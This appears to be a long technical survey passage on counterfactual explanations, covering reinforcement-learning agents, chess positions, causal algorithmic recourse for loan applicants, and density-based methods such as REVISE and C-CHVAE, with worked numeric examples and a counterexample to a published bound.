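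### Looking back instead of ahead

RACCER's explanations are about the future, such as "if the agent moves here, it will shoot." Gajcin and Dusparic call these prefactual. A counterfactual in the everyday sense is about the past, so the search for one should start from an earlier state, not the current one. For example, a pawn on e4 can never return to e3, but the player could have left it on e3 a few moves ago.

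*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) starts from the past instead. Its example is a self-driving car that hits another vehicle. Two counterfactuals show the car safely in a different lane, one to the left and one to the right, and they look equally reasonable. But another car was in the left lane just before the crash, which the final image doesn't show, so only the change to the right could have prevented the crash.

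Given a failure, ACTER goes back a fixed number of steps and searches for a different sequence of actions that avoids it. It first replays the episode with every chance event unchanged, including the behaviour of other cars, to check that the new actions would have worked. It then varies the chance events to test whether the same actions would also work in similar situations. The search favours changing few actions, by small amounts and as late as possible. Never entering the street would also have avoided the crash, but a driver learns more from advice to slow down slightly a few moments before it.

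Both methods require a simulator, and ACTER's must also be able to repeat the chance events. Such a simulator is easy to build for a board game, but nobody has one for a loan applicant.

### Game images that look right and break the rules

For agents that play video games from images, researchers have mostly trained a network to learn what a realistic state looks like. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) did this for several Atari games.

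Their method first trains a network to compress each game image into 16 numbers and redraw it from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. A second network is trained to predict the action probabilities from the 16 numbers alone, while the first is trained to make this impossible. Any information about the agent's choice in the redrawn image must then come from the action probabilities.

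To explain a state, the method changes the agent's internal representation of it as little as possible until the desired action becomes likely. It makes this change in a smoothed version of the representation, because points between real examples otherwise tend to produce unrealistic images. It then redraws the original image with the new action probabilities.

This process does not include the rules of the game. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019), an early version of the work, criticised methods that swap or fill in regions of an image because they easily violate a game's rules. But one of the paper's own counterfactuals breaks the rules of Seaquest by showing two submarines, when the player controls only one. No training image contained two submarines, but the network drew one at each of two likely places. The network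 also tends to lose small objects such as shots, which cover few pixels but can decide a game.

Most of the images were more convincing than that. Thirty people who had just played Space Invaders rated images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Images from the game averaged 4.97, the counterfactuals 4.00, and images from a simplified version of the method 1.93. The difference between real images and counterfactuals was not statistically significant, but because the study was small and the gap was almost a whole point, this is weak evidence that people can't tell them apart.

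Another study by Olson and colleagues tested whether an explanation has to show a possible state to be useful. Sixty participants watched two agents play Space Invaders equally well and had to say which was flawed. The flawed agent could not see its own ship. Half then saw generated counterfactuals, and the other half saw real frames, chosen from 25 million as the nearest ones in which the agent acted differently.

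| | Generated counterfactuals | Real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flawed agent before explanations | 57% | 63% |
| Found it after explanations | 90% | 47% |
| Also identified the flaw | 60% | 17% |

The drop from 63% to 47% is not statistically significant, but the real frames clearly did not help. All of them were possible, but many differed greatly from the original, with rows of enemies added or the whole game reset, and participants could not tell which difference mattered. The generated images were less faithful to the game but changed little besides what mattered to the agent. The ship never moved in the flawed agent's counterfactuals, which revealed the flaw.

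The study tested only one game and one flaw, and participants also had the help of highlighted differences and a summary chart of their answers. The result is still evidence against requiring every explanation to show a reachable, or even possible, state. These participants were inspecting an agent, so they did not need to reach the states they saw, as a chess player preparing an attack would.

### Repairing illegal chess positions

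An easier approach is to alter positions freely and repair any illegal ones. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, does this for attribution rather than counterfactuals. He removes many sets of pieces from a position, uses a chess engine to estimate White's chance of winning each time, and averages the results into a Shapley value for every piece. Removing pieces often produces boards that the engine can't evaluate, so he applies three repairs.

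| Problem | Repair | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| An engine cannot evaluate a board without a king | Never remove a king | The explanation can do without the king's contribution |
| The position is illegal with this player to move | Give the other player the move | Whose turn it is matters little beside the missing pieces |
| The position is illegal whoever moves | Score it as a draw | Such positions are rare or roughly balanced |

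Each assumption can fail. Spinnato shows a position from a tournament game in which the best move is a quiet king move, and his method cannot give the king credit for it. Whose turn it is often decides a chess game, for instance when two queens attack each other. If removing a piece also changes the turn, the piece's score includes the value of that turn. A position with both kings in check is illegal whoever moves, so it is scored as a draw (0.5) even if one side is a queen ahead.

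After these repairs the engine can evaluate every board, but many boards still cannot be reached from the original. Spinnato acknowledges this and presents the scores as a teaching aid, following chess teachers who ask pupils to imagine a piece gone. In one of his examples, Black is winning easily, and a white pawn on f4 gets a score in Black's favour because White could give checkmate in several altered positions without it. A pupil can learn from this score that the pawn is in the way of White's own pieces, but removing it might not help White in the actual game.

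Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, makes smaller changes. She tests whether language models' explanations of their chess moves match the moves they choose. In one experiment, she shifted a king or a pawn in each of 25 endgame puzzles while keeping the position legal. The models chose a different move in 96% of the altered puzzles, and their highest-probability move changed in all of them. The explanations also changed, with an average text similarity of only 0.203, although some stock phrases remained.

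This repair assumes that a legal position that differs by one shifted piece is close to the original. The boards are similar, but shifting a pawn can turn a win into a draw, and Parfenova does not expect the original solution to still work. If a model then gives a different move, that move may be right because the puzzle is different. The answer must also change if the shifted piece is the one moved in the original answer, because the models name a move by its starting and final squares.

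The experiment was also meant to test whether the explanations still pointed to the chosen move after the shift. Another model tried to infer the move from each explanation after Parfenova removed explicit mentions of it. Its guess changed in 81.6% of the altered puzzles, but never from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The model was so rarely right on these puzzles before the shift that its accuracy could hardly have fallen.

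## A loan applicant whose salary raises her savings

A few equations can serve as a rough substitute for a simulator of a loan applicant's life, which nobody has. Suppose an applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in savings. The bank's model approves a loan when salary plus five times savings reaches 225,000. She scores 200,000, so the model rejects her application. If only one feature changes, she needs a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000.

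The example comes from *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020). The title is the usual term for the steps a person can take to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. People in the example save 30% of their salary, so a raise of 10,000 also adds 3,000 to the applicant's savings. Each extra dollar of salary therefore adds 2.5 points instead of one, and a salary of 85,000 is enough.

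| | Salary | Savings | Score | What she has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 | |
| Salary changes alone | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 | Get a raise of 25,000 and save none of it |
| Savings change alone | 75,000 | 30,000 | 225,000 | Put aside another 5,000 |
| Salary changes and savings follow | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 | Get a raise of 10,000 |

### Working out the effect of a raise

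Two equations describe how the features arise:

$$\text{salary}=U_1,\qquad \text{savings}=0.3\times\text{salary}+U_2$$

Together they form a structural causal model, which has one equation for each feature. Each equation gives the feature's value from its causes and an unobserved personal term, *U*. In the savings equation, *U* covers everything besides salary that affects her savings, such as thrift or an inheritance. A causal graph shows only which features affect which. Here it has a single arrow, from salary to savings.

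Karimi and colleagues use a three-step procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to predict what a raise would do for this particular applicant. The procedure is still standard, and *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes the same steps.

1. Abduction works out her personal terms from her present features. Her salary term is 75,000. Her savings term is 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500, so she has 2,500 more than is typical for her salary.
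2. Action replaces the equation for salary with the new value, 85,000. The savings equation and her personal term of 2,500 stay as they were.
3. Prediction computes the other features again. Her savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

Without abduction, the answer would be wrong, because the typical person with a salary of 85,000 has savings of 25,500 and scores only 212,500, which is too low to get the loan.

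The direction of causation matters too. In the data that Karimi and colleagues simulated from these equations, each extra dollar of savings goes with about 3.1 extra dollars of salary. A method that relied on this correlation would calculate that the applicant needs only about 3,080 more in savings, because it would predict a 9,600 rise in her salary as well. But saving more does not raise her salary, so she would score 215,400 and the model would refuse her again.

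### Searching for actions instead of end points

Instead of the closest counterfactual, Karimi and colleagues propose searching for the cheapest action:

$$\min_{A}\;\mathrm{cost}(A;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x'_A)=y'\;\text{ and }\;A\in\mathcal{A}$$

Here *A* is a set of interventions that each set a feature to a chosen value, and 𝒜 contains the actions available to this person. The counterfactual *x'_A* is the result of abduction, action and prediction. One can also require *x'_A* to be plausible.

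The cost of an action covers only the features that she changes herself, so it leaves out the 3,000 that her raise adds to her savings. Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the feature's range in the data. On this scale, putting aside 5,000 has about twice the cost of getting a raise of 10,000. The counterfactual with the raise is still slightly farther from the factual, because distance includes the changes in both salary and savings. A search for the closest counterfactual would therefore miss the action with the lower cost.

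They also prove that making the changes in a closest counterfactual generally produces that counterfactual only if the changed features affect no others. For example, if the applicant raises her salary to 100,000, her savings rise to 32,500 and her score to 262,500, far more than she needs. To reach the point in the table, she would have to get rid of 7,500 of her savings.

They tried the method on German credit records, using equations they fitted by linear regression. The model rated a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow 1,938 over 24 months as a risky customer. In the closest counterfactual, he was 38. The action that took the least effort was to apply a year later for 800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort than waiting until he was 38. For 50 such people, actions copied from closest counterfactuals took on average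 39% more effort than the least-effort action when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. These results depend on the fitted equations being right, and on a measure of effort that treats waiting six years as worse than borrowing less.

In this example, the man cannot set the repayment period directly, but it can change as a result of something else. Methods that treat features as independent cannot represent such a feature, because they can only hold it fixed or let it vary freely.

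An action can also leave a feature's usual causes in place. Someone who borrows money from family to increase her bank balance can keep saving from her salary, so the action adds to the savings equation instead of replacing it. Karimi and colleagues give a second version of their formula, for additive actions, and whoever sets up the search has to decide which version fits each feature.

### When the recommended action fails

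In the salary example, ignoring cause and effect makes the applicant do more than necessary, but she still gets the loan. It can also lead an applicant to do too little. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) describe a lender who grants a loan when income exceeds spending by at least 1 unit of money. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5. If income and spending were independent, a raise of 0.5 would be enough.

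But spending rises with income, by α for each unit. A raise of δ then widens the gap by only (1 − α)δ, so she needs

$$\delta=\frac{0.5}{1-\alpha}$$

If α is 0.8, the recommended raise of 0.5 widens the gap to just 0.6, and the lender refuses her again. She needs a raise of 2.5. If α is 1 or more, no raise will get her the loan. The recommendation was still a valid counterfactual, since the model does approve an applicant with an income of 1.5 and spending of 0.5, but the raise would increase her spending as well as her income.

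### An early method: causes inside the distance

The first attempts to bring causes into the search kept the closest counterfactual and changed the distance. Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, used the ordinary distance for features without known causes. For a feature *v* with known causes, they measured how far its new value was from the value that its equation *g* predicts:

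$$d_{\text{causal}}(x'_v)=d\bigl(x'_v,\;g_v(\text{causes of }v\text{ in }x')\bigr)$$

The method generated counterfactuals with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a few numbers and produces a new input from them. One version used the causal equations. A second used simple rules, such as "age cannot decrease", and a third learned from yes-or-no labels on whether earlier counterfactuals were feasible.

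The comparison method, CEM, used an autoencoder to keep counterfactuals close to the data but did not account for causal relationships. The tests used an artificial data set with three features, a published model of how growing conditions affect Sangiovese grapes, and 15,691 records from the Adult census data. The artificial data and the grape model were both Bayesian networks, which are causal graphs with a probability distribution for each feature given its causes.

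| Data set | Rule tested | Score of CEM for obeying it |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial network | When both causes rise, so does their effect | 0 |
| Sangiovese grapes | Numbers of shoots and bunches rise or fall together | About 40% |
| Adult | Age does not fall, and more education means greater age | About 40% |

All the causal versions scored higher than CEM on every data set. The version that learned from labels scored nearly 80% on the rule that age cannot fall, using 100 labelled examples. Nearly all counterfactuals from every method changed the model's output, so CEM scored low because its counterfactuals broke the rules.

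Two details of the test made CEM's results look worse. For the two networks, the score is the harmonic mean of two percentages, one for increases and one for decreases, so it is zero if a method fails completely on either. In the Adult test, Mahajan and colleagues selected records so that higher incomes went with lower ages. Counterfactuals that stayed close to the data therefore tended to lower the age, which the rule forbids. The Adult test shows that a plausible counterfactual can break causal rules, but it doesn't show how often plausibility and causal rules conflict in ordinary data.

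Obeying the rules did not make a counterfactual sensible in other ways. For an unmarried 41-year-old manual worker with some college education, CEM's counterfactuals included a master's degree at 41 or even at 40. The causal methods raised his age to between 44 and 47, which left time for the degree. But in the examples shown, they also gave him a spouse and an office job and changed his race from "Other" to "White", because no rule prevented this.

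Karimi and colleagues criticise the method for having no abduction step. In the salary example, the distance would penalise savings of 28,000 at a salary of 85,000, because the equation without her personal term predicts 25,500. It would also penalise anyone who increased her savings directly, which would steer the search towards features without causes, such as age and birthplace. Mahajan and colleagues reply that people can seldom change a feature independently of its causes. Someone's rent, for example, can't exceed her income. Where an independent change is possible, they suggest treating the feature as if it had no causes. This removes the penalty, but the method still searches for a nearby end point rather than an action that takes little effort.

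### When the equations are unknown

All of this assumes that we know the equations. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that without the true equations, we cannot in general guarantee that an action will work, even with unlimited data, except when the action changes a feature that affects no others.

Plečko and colleagues give a simple example of the difficulty. A yes-or-no feature *X* affects a score *W*, and the model approves anyone whose *W* is at least 1. There are two possible worlds:

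| | *W* without *X* | *W* with *X* | Applicant with *U* = 0.5 after adding *X* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world | *U* | 1 + *U* | 1.5, approved |
| Second world | *U* | 1 − *U* | 0.5, refused |

The personal term *U* follows a bell curve centred on zero, so 1 + *U* and 1 − *U* have the same distribution. Records from the two worlds therefore look identical, and so would the results of a randomised experiment, because each person either has *X* or doesn't. To tell the worlds apart, one would have to see the same person both with and without *X*, with her personal term unchanged.

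Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues respond with two methods that aim for a high probability of success. Both need the causal graph but not the equations. The first assumes that each personal term is added to the effect of the causes and follows a bell curve. It then uses Gaussian processes, a way of representing uncertainty about an unknown function, to average over the many equations that could have produced the data. Since the result is a range of possible counterfactuals, the method requires a safety margin:

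$$\mathbb{E}[f(x'_A)]\;\ge\;0.5+\gamma\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[f(x'_A)]}$$

The model's output *f* is a probability here, and 0.5 is the threshold for approval. A larger γ makes the recommendation safer but usually requires a larger change.

The second method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates an action's average effect on people who match the individual on the features the action leaves unchanged, so it omits some of what abduction would infer about that individual. In the salary example, it would omit the applicant's extra 2,500 and recommend a salary of 90,000 instead of 85,000, before any safety margin.

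They tested the methods on simulated loan applicants with seven features. Because they had written the true equations, they could check whether each recommended action would have got the applicant the loan.

| Source of the equations | Success, linear model | Success, neural network | Success, random forest | Cost, linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15.8 |
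| Linear regression | 19% | 80% | 94% | 15.4 |
| Kernel regression, which can fit curves | 41% | 87% | 92% | 15.6 |
| Gaussian processes with a margin | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average effect on similar people, with a margin | 94% | 95% | 100% | 23.7 |

The two regressions did worst with the linear model. The smallest sufficient change stops at the boundary, where a small error in the equations can cause a refusal. Gaussian processes avoided this by recommending changes 14% larger than those from the true equations, while the average-effect method's changes were 50% larger. In a smaller simulation where the personal terms were not simply added, the average-effect method succeeded every time and the Gaussian processes 95% of the time. The methods had the correct graph in all these tests, so the results don't show what happens when the graph is wrong.

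### When the arrows are unknown

Salary and savings rise together in the data, but without further assumptions we can't tell which causes which. More generally, several causal graphs can fit the same data equally well. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, look for a single action that works under all of them. In their introductory example, a mortgage lender can't tell whether saving reduces debt or debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under each graph fails under the other, but setting both savings and debt works under both and takes only slightly more effort.

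Sometimes no action works under every graph. Suppose the applicant can change only her salary and the model uses only her savings. If the arrow runs from savings to salary, a raise will not affect her savings, so no action works under both graphs. Li and colleagues therefore also tried a weaker requirement, that an action work under a set share of the graphs.

They compared the two requirements on 1,000 simulated people. Each person had 20 features that formed a chain of causes, and 20 causal graphs fitted the data.

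| An action must work under | People offered an action | Actions that really worked |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 graphs | 341 | 251 |
| At least 16 of the 20 graphs | 436 | 184 |

The weaker requirement gave more people a recommendation but helped fewer of them, because the true graph could be one of the four under which the action was allowed to fail. All 436 actions passed a second check against the fitted models, which shows that passing such a check is weak evidence that an action will work in the world.

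In another test, simulated loan applicants could change their education, loan amount or income, but not their savings directly. All four graphs that fitted the data had an arrow from income to savings, and the stricter requirement produced an action for 20.0% of applicants. When Li and colleagues added four more graphs with this arrow reversed, the figure fell to 1.9%. Requiring success under only half of the eight graphs raised it to 20.2%, and more of these actions worked than with the original four graphs. The arrow's direction mattered much less when applicants could also change their savings directly, as the stricter requirement then produced an action for more than 90% of them with either set of graphs.

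### Between the first application and the second

Even a correct causal model describes the applicant as she was when she first applied. Plečko and colleagues point out that her personal terms may change before she applies again. In their example, a student who did not attend office hours scores 0 on an exam and needs 1 to pass. Attending would add 1, so she would be certain to pass if nothing else changed. But if her ability stays the same while her stress and sleep vary as they usually do, her chance of passing is only 50%.

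The loan applicant has the same problem if her extra 2,500 was a gift that she has since spent. A raise to 85,000 would then leave her at 212,500 points. Plečko and colleagues propose collecting data on the same people before and after they act on a recommendation. This would show how stable the personal terms are and could also reveal when an assumed causal model is wrong.

The bank's model may change as well. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) distinguish actions that make a person more likely to repay from those that only improve her score, such as opening dummy credit card accounts. If many applicants choose the second kind, the model becomes less accurate, the bank retrains it, and the old advice may stop working. The researchers add the true outcome to the causal model and look for a scoring rule that stays the same when the bank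 retrains it on people who have followed its advice. In tests on credit data, taking causes into account gave people less incentive to game the model. The method assumes that the bank knows the causal graph and the strength of each arrow, which is more than the methods for unknown equations require.

Another approach is to recommend only actions that improve the true outcome. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) compares this improvement-focused recourse with closest counterfactuals and with ordinary causal recourse. One version of improvement-focused recourse needs only the causal graph, but uses less accurate estimates of average effects.

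### How much causal knowledge is enough

The main objection to causal methods is that hardly anyone has the causal model they require. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera accept this but reply that the same objection applies to any method that recommends actions. Treating features as independent is also a causal assumption, and usually a false one. In the spending example, it means setting α to zero. This is a good argument against using closest counterfactuals as advice, but it doesn't make a guessed causal model reliable.

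A stronger reply is that a few causal facts can already help. Afrabandpey and Spranger (2022), in *Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints*, asked four data scientists for simple rules about the Adult data and kept the three that all four agreed on: age can only rise, education can only rise, and more education means greater age. They added these rules to DiCE, which searches by changing features in small steps, and rejected every step that broke one.

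Eighteen people then ranked counterfactuals from both versions without knowing which was which. All of them gave the version with rules a better average rank, and it produced 64.4% of the top-ranked counterfactuals, compared with 35.6% for plain DiCE. In a second study with 16 other people, adding each person's own ratings of how hard each feature was to change made no significant difference. The participants judged how feasible and desirable the counterfactuals looked, so the studies can't show whether anyone could have acted on them successfully.

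Rules of this kind give the direction of an effect but not its size. In the salary example, the direction is enough for safe advice. As long as the applicant's savings would not fall when her salary rises, a salary of 100,000 will get her the loan, whatever share of the raise she saves. The bank needs the equation only to find the lowest salary that would be enough, and a small error in the equation can get her refused. If she saves 20% of any raise instead of 30%, she needs 87,500, and the bank would refuse her at 85,000. For the applicant whose spending rises with her income, the direction shows only that a raise of 0.5 is too small, and the lender has to estimate α to say what raise would be enough.

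## Credit records: searching only where the data lie

A bank rarely knows the equations that link its applicants' features, but it has records of past applicants that show which combinations of values occur. Give Me Some Credit, a public data set, records how often each borrower has paid 30 to 59 days late, 60 to 89 days late, and 90 or more days late. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2020) show what three methods returned for a 36-year-old applicant rejected by a model.

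| | Factual | Growing Spheres | Actionable Recourse | C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times 30–59 days late | 3 | 2.77 | 2 | 0 |
| Times 60–89 days late | 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| Times later still | 4 | 4.08 | 4 | 0 |
| Monthly income | 2,700 | 2,699.92 | 2,700 | 2,753.82 |
| Real estate loans | 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 0 |

Growing Spheres tries random points at increasing distances from the factual until one gets the desired output, so it can return a negative number of loans. Actionable Recourse looks for the easiest changes to the inputs of a linear model and uses only permitted values. Each value it suggests is reasonable alone, but to follow them all, the borrower would have to be a month late less often and two months late more often.

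Because the method makes only changes that help, the linear model must have raised this borrower's score for the longer delays. Linear models can have such odd weights when their inputs are strongly correlated. A developer would want to know about this, but the borrower should not act on it.

C-CHVAE returned a record with no late payments, which is typical of people the model correctly accepts. The record is plausible, but a borrower who has paid late can't erase those delays. She could reach it only by paying on time until they no longer count.

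### Moving through a compressed version of the data

C-CHVAE and an earlier method, REVISE, both train a variational autoencoder on the records, the type of network that Mahajan and colleagues used. Its encoder compresses a record into a few numbers, called the latent code, and its decoder turns a code back into a record. Because the code is so short, the network has to use regularities in the data. If credit limits follow incomes, for example, one number can represent both.

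The search for a counterfactual then has four steps:

1. Encode the factual.
2. Change the code a little.
3. Decode the changed code into a complete record.
4. Run the bank's model on this record, and go back to step 2 if the output is still the old one.

In the invented lender's records, credit limits stay within £200 of monthly income, so the code could be a single number *z* that the decoder turns into an income and a limit both equal to *z*. The refused applicant has the code 2,500. Raising it to 3,034 gives a score of 9,102, just above the threshold of 9,100. The resulting counterfactual is at a distance of 2.1 from the factual, compared with 1.6 for the closest counterfactual and 2.0 for the data-supported one. The search misses the data-supported one because a single number can describe only the middle of the band, where income and limit are equal. A second number for the gap between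 income and limit would let the search find it.

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, introduced REVISE. They want the nearest record that the model accepts and whose density *p* is above a chosen level. Since they don't know *p*, they search only among records that the decoder *G* produces:

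$$\min_{z}\;\ell\bigl(f(G(z)),1\bigr)+\lambda\,c\bigl(x,G(z)\bigr)$$

The loss ℓ is small when the model *f* gives the desired output, 1, and *c* is the distance between the factual and the decoded record. REVISE starts from the factual's code and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the total fastest, until the output changes. REVISE only works with models that let us compute this direction, which excludes ordinary decision trees.

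C-CHVAE comes from Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*. It looks for the smallest change δ to the code:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\lVert\delta\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad f\bigl(g(m(x)+\delta)\bigr)\neq f(x)$$

Here *m* is the encoder and *g* the decoder. The method samples codes in a thin shell around the factual's code, decodes them and runs the model on the results. If none is valid, it widens the shell and tries again. It works with any model because it only needs the model's outputs. Features that can't change, such as age, keep their values, but the encoding and decoding depend on them, so that the other features suit a person of that age.

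The two methods also measure distance differently. REVISE compares records, while C-CHVAE compares codes and so doesn't need a rule for how far apart two occupations are. But the distance between codes depends on how the autoencoder happened to arrange them, and it means nothing to a borrower.

One test in the 2019 paper used 10,000 simulated points in three clusters and a model that accepted every point above a height of 6. For points in the lower right cluster, Growing Spheres and Actionable Recourse produced counterfactuals directly above them, in a corner with no data. Most of C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were inside a cluster.

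### Estimating the density directly

Instead of relying on a decoder, a method can estimate how common each record is and reject the rare ones. Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, take up a version of this idea by Artelt and Hammer:

$$\min_{x'}\;d(x,x')+\lambda\,\ell\bigl(f(x'),y'\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad p(x'\mid y')\ge\delta$$

The density *p(x'|y')* covers only records with the desired outcome *y'*, because it doesn't help an applicant to be typical of people who were refused. The threshold δ sets how common the counterfactual has to be. Wielopolski and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty of max(δ − *p*, 0). The penalty is zero once the density reaches δ, so it does not push every applicant towards the most typical record.

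They estimate the density with a normalising flow, a chain of reversible transformations that turns a simple bell-shaped distribution into one that resembles the data. The flow gives a density for any record because we can compute how much each transformation stretches or squeezes the space. The same group's *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (2024) used flows the same way for single counterfactuals.

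*CeFlow* (2023) uses a normalizing flow as the encoder and decoder instead of a variational autoencoder. Running the flow backwards recovers the original input exactly from its code, while a variational autoencoder recovers it only approximately.

Forests of decision trees can do the same job. Dandl, Blesch and colleagues (2024), in *COUNTARFACTUALS*, use an adversarial random forest, which learns by comparing real records with synthetic ones. The first synthetic records ignore all dependence between features, and a random forest learns to distinguish them from real records. Its trees sort similar records into groups called leaves. The method then creates better synthetic records by drawing each feature separately within a leaf, and it trains a new forest on those. It stops when a forest can no longer tell real from synthetic. The estimated density is

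$$\hat p(x)=\sum_{l\,:\,x\in l}\pi_l\prod_j\hat p_{l,j}(x_j)$$

where π is the share of real records in leaf *l*, averaged over the trees, and the product treats features as independent within that leaf. In the lender's example, the trees would cut the diagonal band into many small boxes. Income and credit limit vary independently inside each box, but the boxes together follow the diagonal.

The forest can also generate counterfactuals. It treats the model's prediction as another feature, fixes it at the desired value, keeps some of the factual's feature values and samples the rest. Dandl and colleagues tried this on coffee beans from Taiwan that their model had rated as bad. One counterfactual changed the country to Colombia, the altitude from 800 to 1,736 metres, and the variety to Caturra, the most common in the Colombian records. These changes are consistent with each other, but the counterfactual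 also changed the harvest year from 2014 to 2013, which a grower cannot do.

Dandl and colleagues tested the forest on simulated data, where they knew the true density. The forest's estimate had a median rank correlation of 0.84 with the true density, compared with 0.69 for a common substitute, the distance to the nearest recorded case. Generating counterfactuals directly from the forest was also the fastest method on average.

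### What data support costs

The 2020 paper by Pawelczyk and colleagues writes the data-supported counterfactual, here *d*, as

$$d=\arg\min_{x'}\lVert x'-x\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=+1\;\text{ and }\;p_{\text{data}}(x')>0$$

Without the last condition, the formula gives the closest counterfactual, *s*. That condition can only remove options, so *d* is never closer to the original input than *s*. The paper calls closest counterfactuals "sparse", although its definition does not count how many features change.

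Requiring the density to be above zero can be a very weak condition. If the data follow a bell curve, the density is above zero everywhere, so the condition excludes nothing and the two counterfactuals are the same. A threshold such as δ avoids this, but someone has to choose it.

The researchers compared counterfactuals on real data by how many percentiles each feature had to move. In a made-up example from their 2019 paper, raising monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000 moves a person from the 40th to the 95th percentile, a shift of 55 points. They measured both the total shift over all features and the largest single shift. Their data sets were Give Me Some Credit and HELOC, which has 8,291 complete records of homeowners who applied for a line of credit. On both data sets, C-CHVAE's counterfactuals tended to require larger shifts than those from Growing Spheres and Actionable Recourse,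 by either measure.

This difference may overstate how much more a record must change for the data to support the result. C-CHVAE minimises the change in the code rather than in the record itself, so it may miss a record that the data also support and that requires less change.

### A bound that does not hold

Pawelczyk and colleagues also state that a counterfactual supported by the data requires changes less than twice as large as those for the closest counterfactual. Their proof has a gap, though the guarantee would be useful to an applicant if it held.

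The proof supposes a perfect generator, which can produce the factual *x* exactly. It begins with the triangle inequality, which says that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Applied to the closest counterfactual, this gives

$$\lVert x-d\rVert\;\le\;\lVert x-s\rVert+\lVert s-d\rVert$$

The proof then replaces the last term with the distance from *s* to *x*, so the right-hand side becomes twice the cost of *s*. This step is valid only if *d* is at least as close to *s* as *x* is. The paper justifies the step by how the search chooses *d*, but the search chooses the accepted record nearest to *x*, and that record may be far from *s*.

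The bound fails in a simple case. Suppose all the data lie on a horizontal line and the factual input is at the origin. The model approves any point at a height of 1 or more, or at a horizontal distance of 10 or more.

| | Position | Cost | Distance from the closest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Closest counterfactual | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Data-supported counterfactual | (10, 0) | 10 | 10.05 |

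A generator that turns a number *z* into the point (*z*, 0) is perfect for these data, so the case meets the paper's stated conditions. Data support still requires a change ten times as large. The step in the proof would require 10.05 to be at most 1. If approval on the line started at 1,000 instead of 10, data support would require a change 1,000 times as large, so no fixed multiple can bound the increase. The result also doesn't depend on the line having no width, since the required change would still be 10 if the data filled a band between heights of −0.1 and 0.1.

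The statement holds if we add a condition. If some accepted, data-supported record is no farther from the closest counterfactual than the factual is, then the closest data-supported counterfactual is at most twice as far from the factual as the closest counterfactual overall. The lender's example meets this condition, with a distance of 2.0 when data support is required and 1.6 when it isn't. A bank has to search its records to find out whether the condition holds for a particular applicant.

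### When the bank replaces its model

An applicant may need a year to follow a recommendation, and by then the bank may have a new model. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals remain valid after such a change. They generated counterfactuals for a linear model or a random forest, then checked them on other models of both types with similar error rates.

C-CHVAE's counterfactuals remained valid more often than those of the other two methods for almost all the models, but slightly less often on HELOC when a linear model replaced a random forest.

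The likely reason is that models fitted to the same data have to agree only where there are data. Suppose the invented lender replaces its score, twice the income plus the credit limit, with income plus twice the limit. The two scores differ by at most £200 for every recorded applicant, so the new model makes nearly the same decisions for them.

| Counterfactual | Income | Credit limit | Old score | New score |
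|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | £3,300 | £2,500 | £9,100 | £8,300 |
| Data-supported | £3,100 | £2,900 | £9,100 | £8,900 |
| From the autoencoder | £3,034 | £3,034 | £9,102 | £9,102 |

With the threshold still at £9,100, the closest counterfactual fails by £800. The data-supported one fails by £200, because it lies at the edge of the band. Only the record in the middle of the band satisfies both models.

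Going farther past the boundary can also make a counterfactual more robust. An income of £4,100 with an unchanged credit limit would satisfy both of the lender's models, but at a distance of 3.2 instead of 2.1. C-CHVAE's counterfactuals generally require larger changes than its rivals', so some of their robustness may come from going farther. The experiments did not compare them with closest counterfactuals pushed a similar amount past the boundary, so they can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of staying where the data lie.

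Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, build a generator, DensityFlow, around the same idea. They train a classifier to recognise each of the *K* ordinary classes plus one extra class of random noise spread evenly over the input space. With ideal training, its raw scores *z* reveal the density:

$$z_k(x)-z_{K+1}(x)=\log p(x\mid k)+\text{constant}$$

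A record that looks much more like an approved applicant than like noise must lie where approved applicants are common. DensityFlow moves the applicant's original record towards such a region while keeping the change small.

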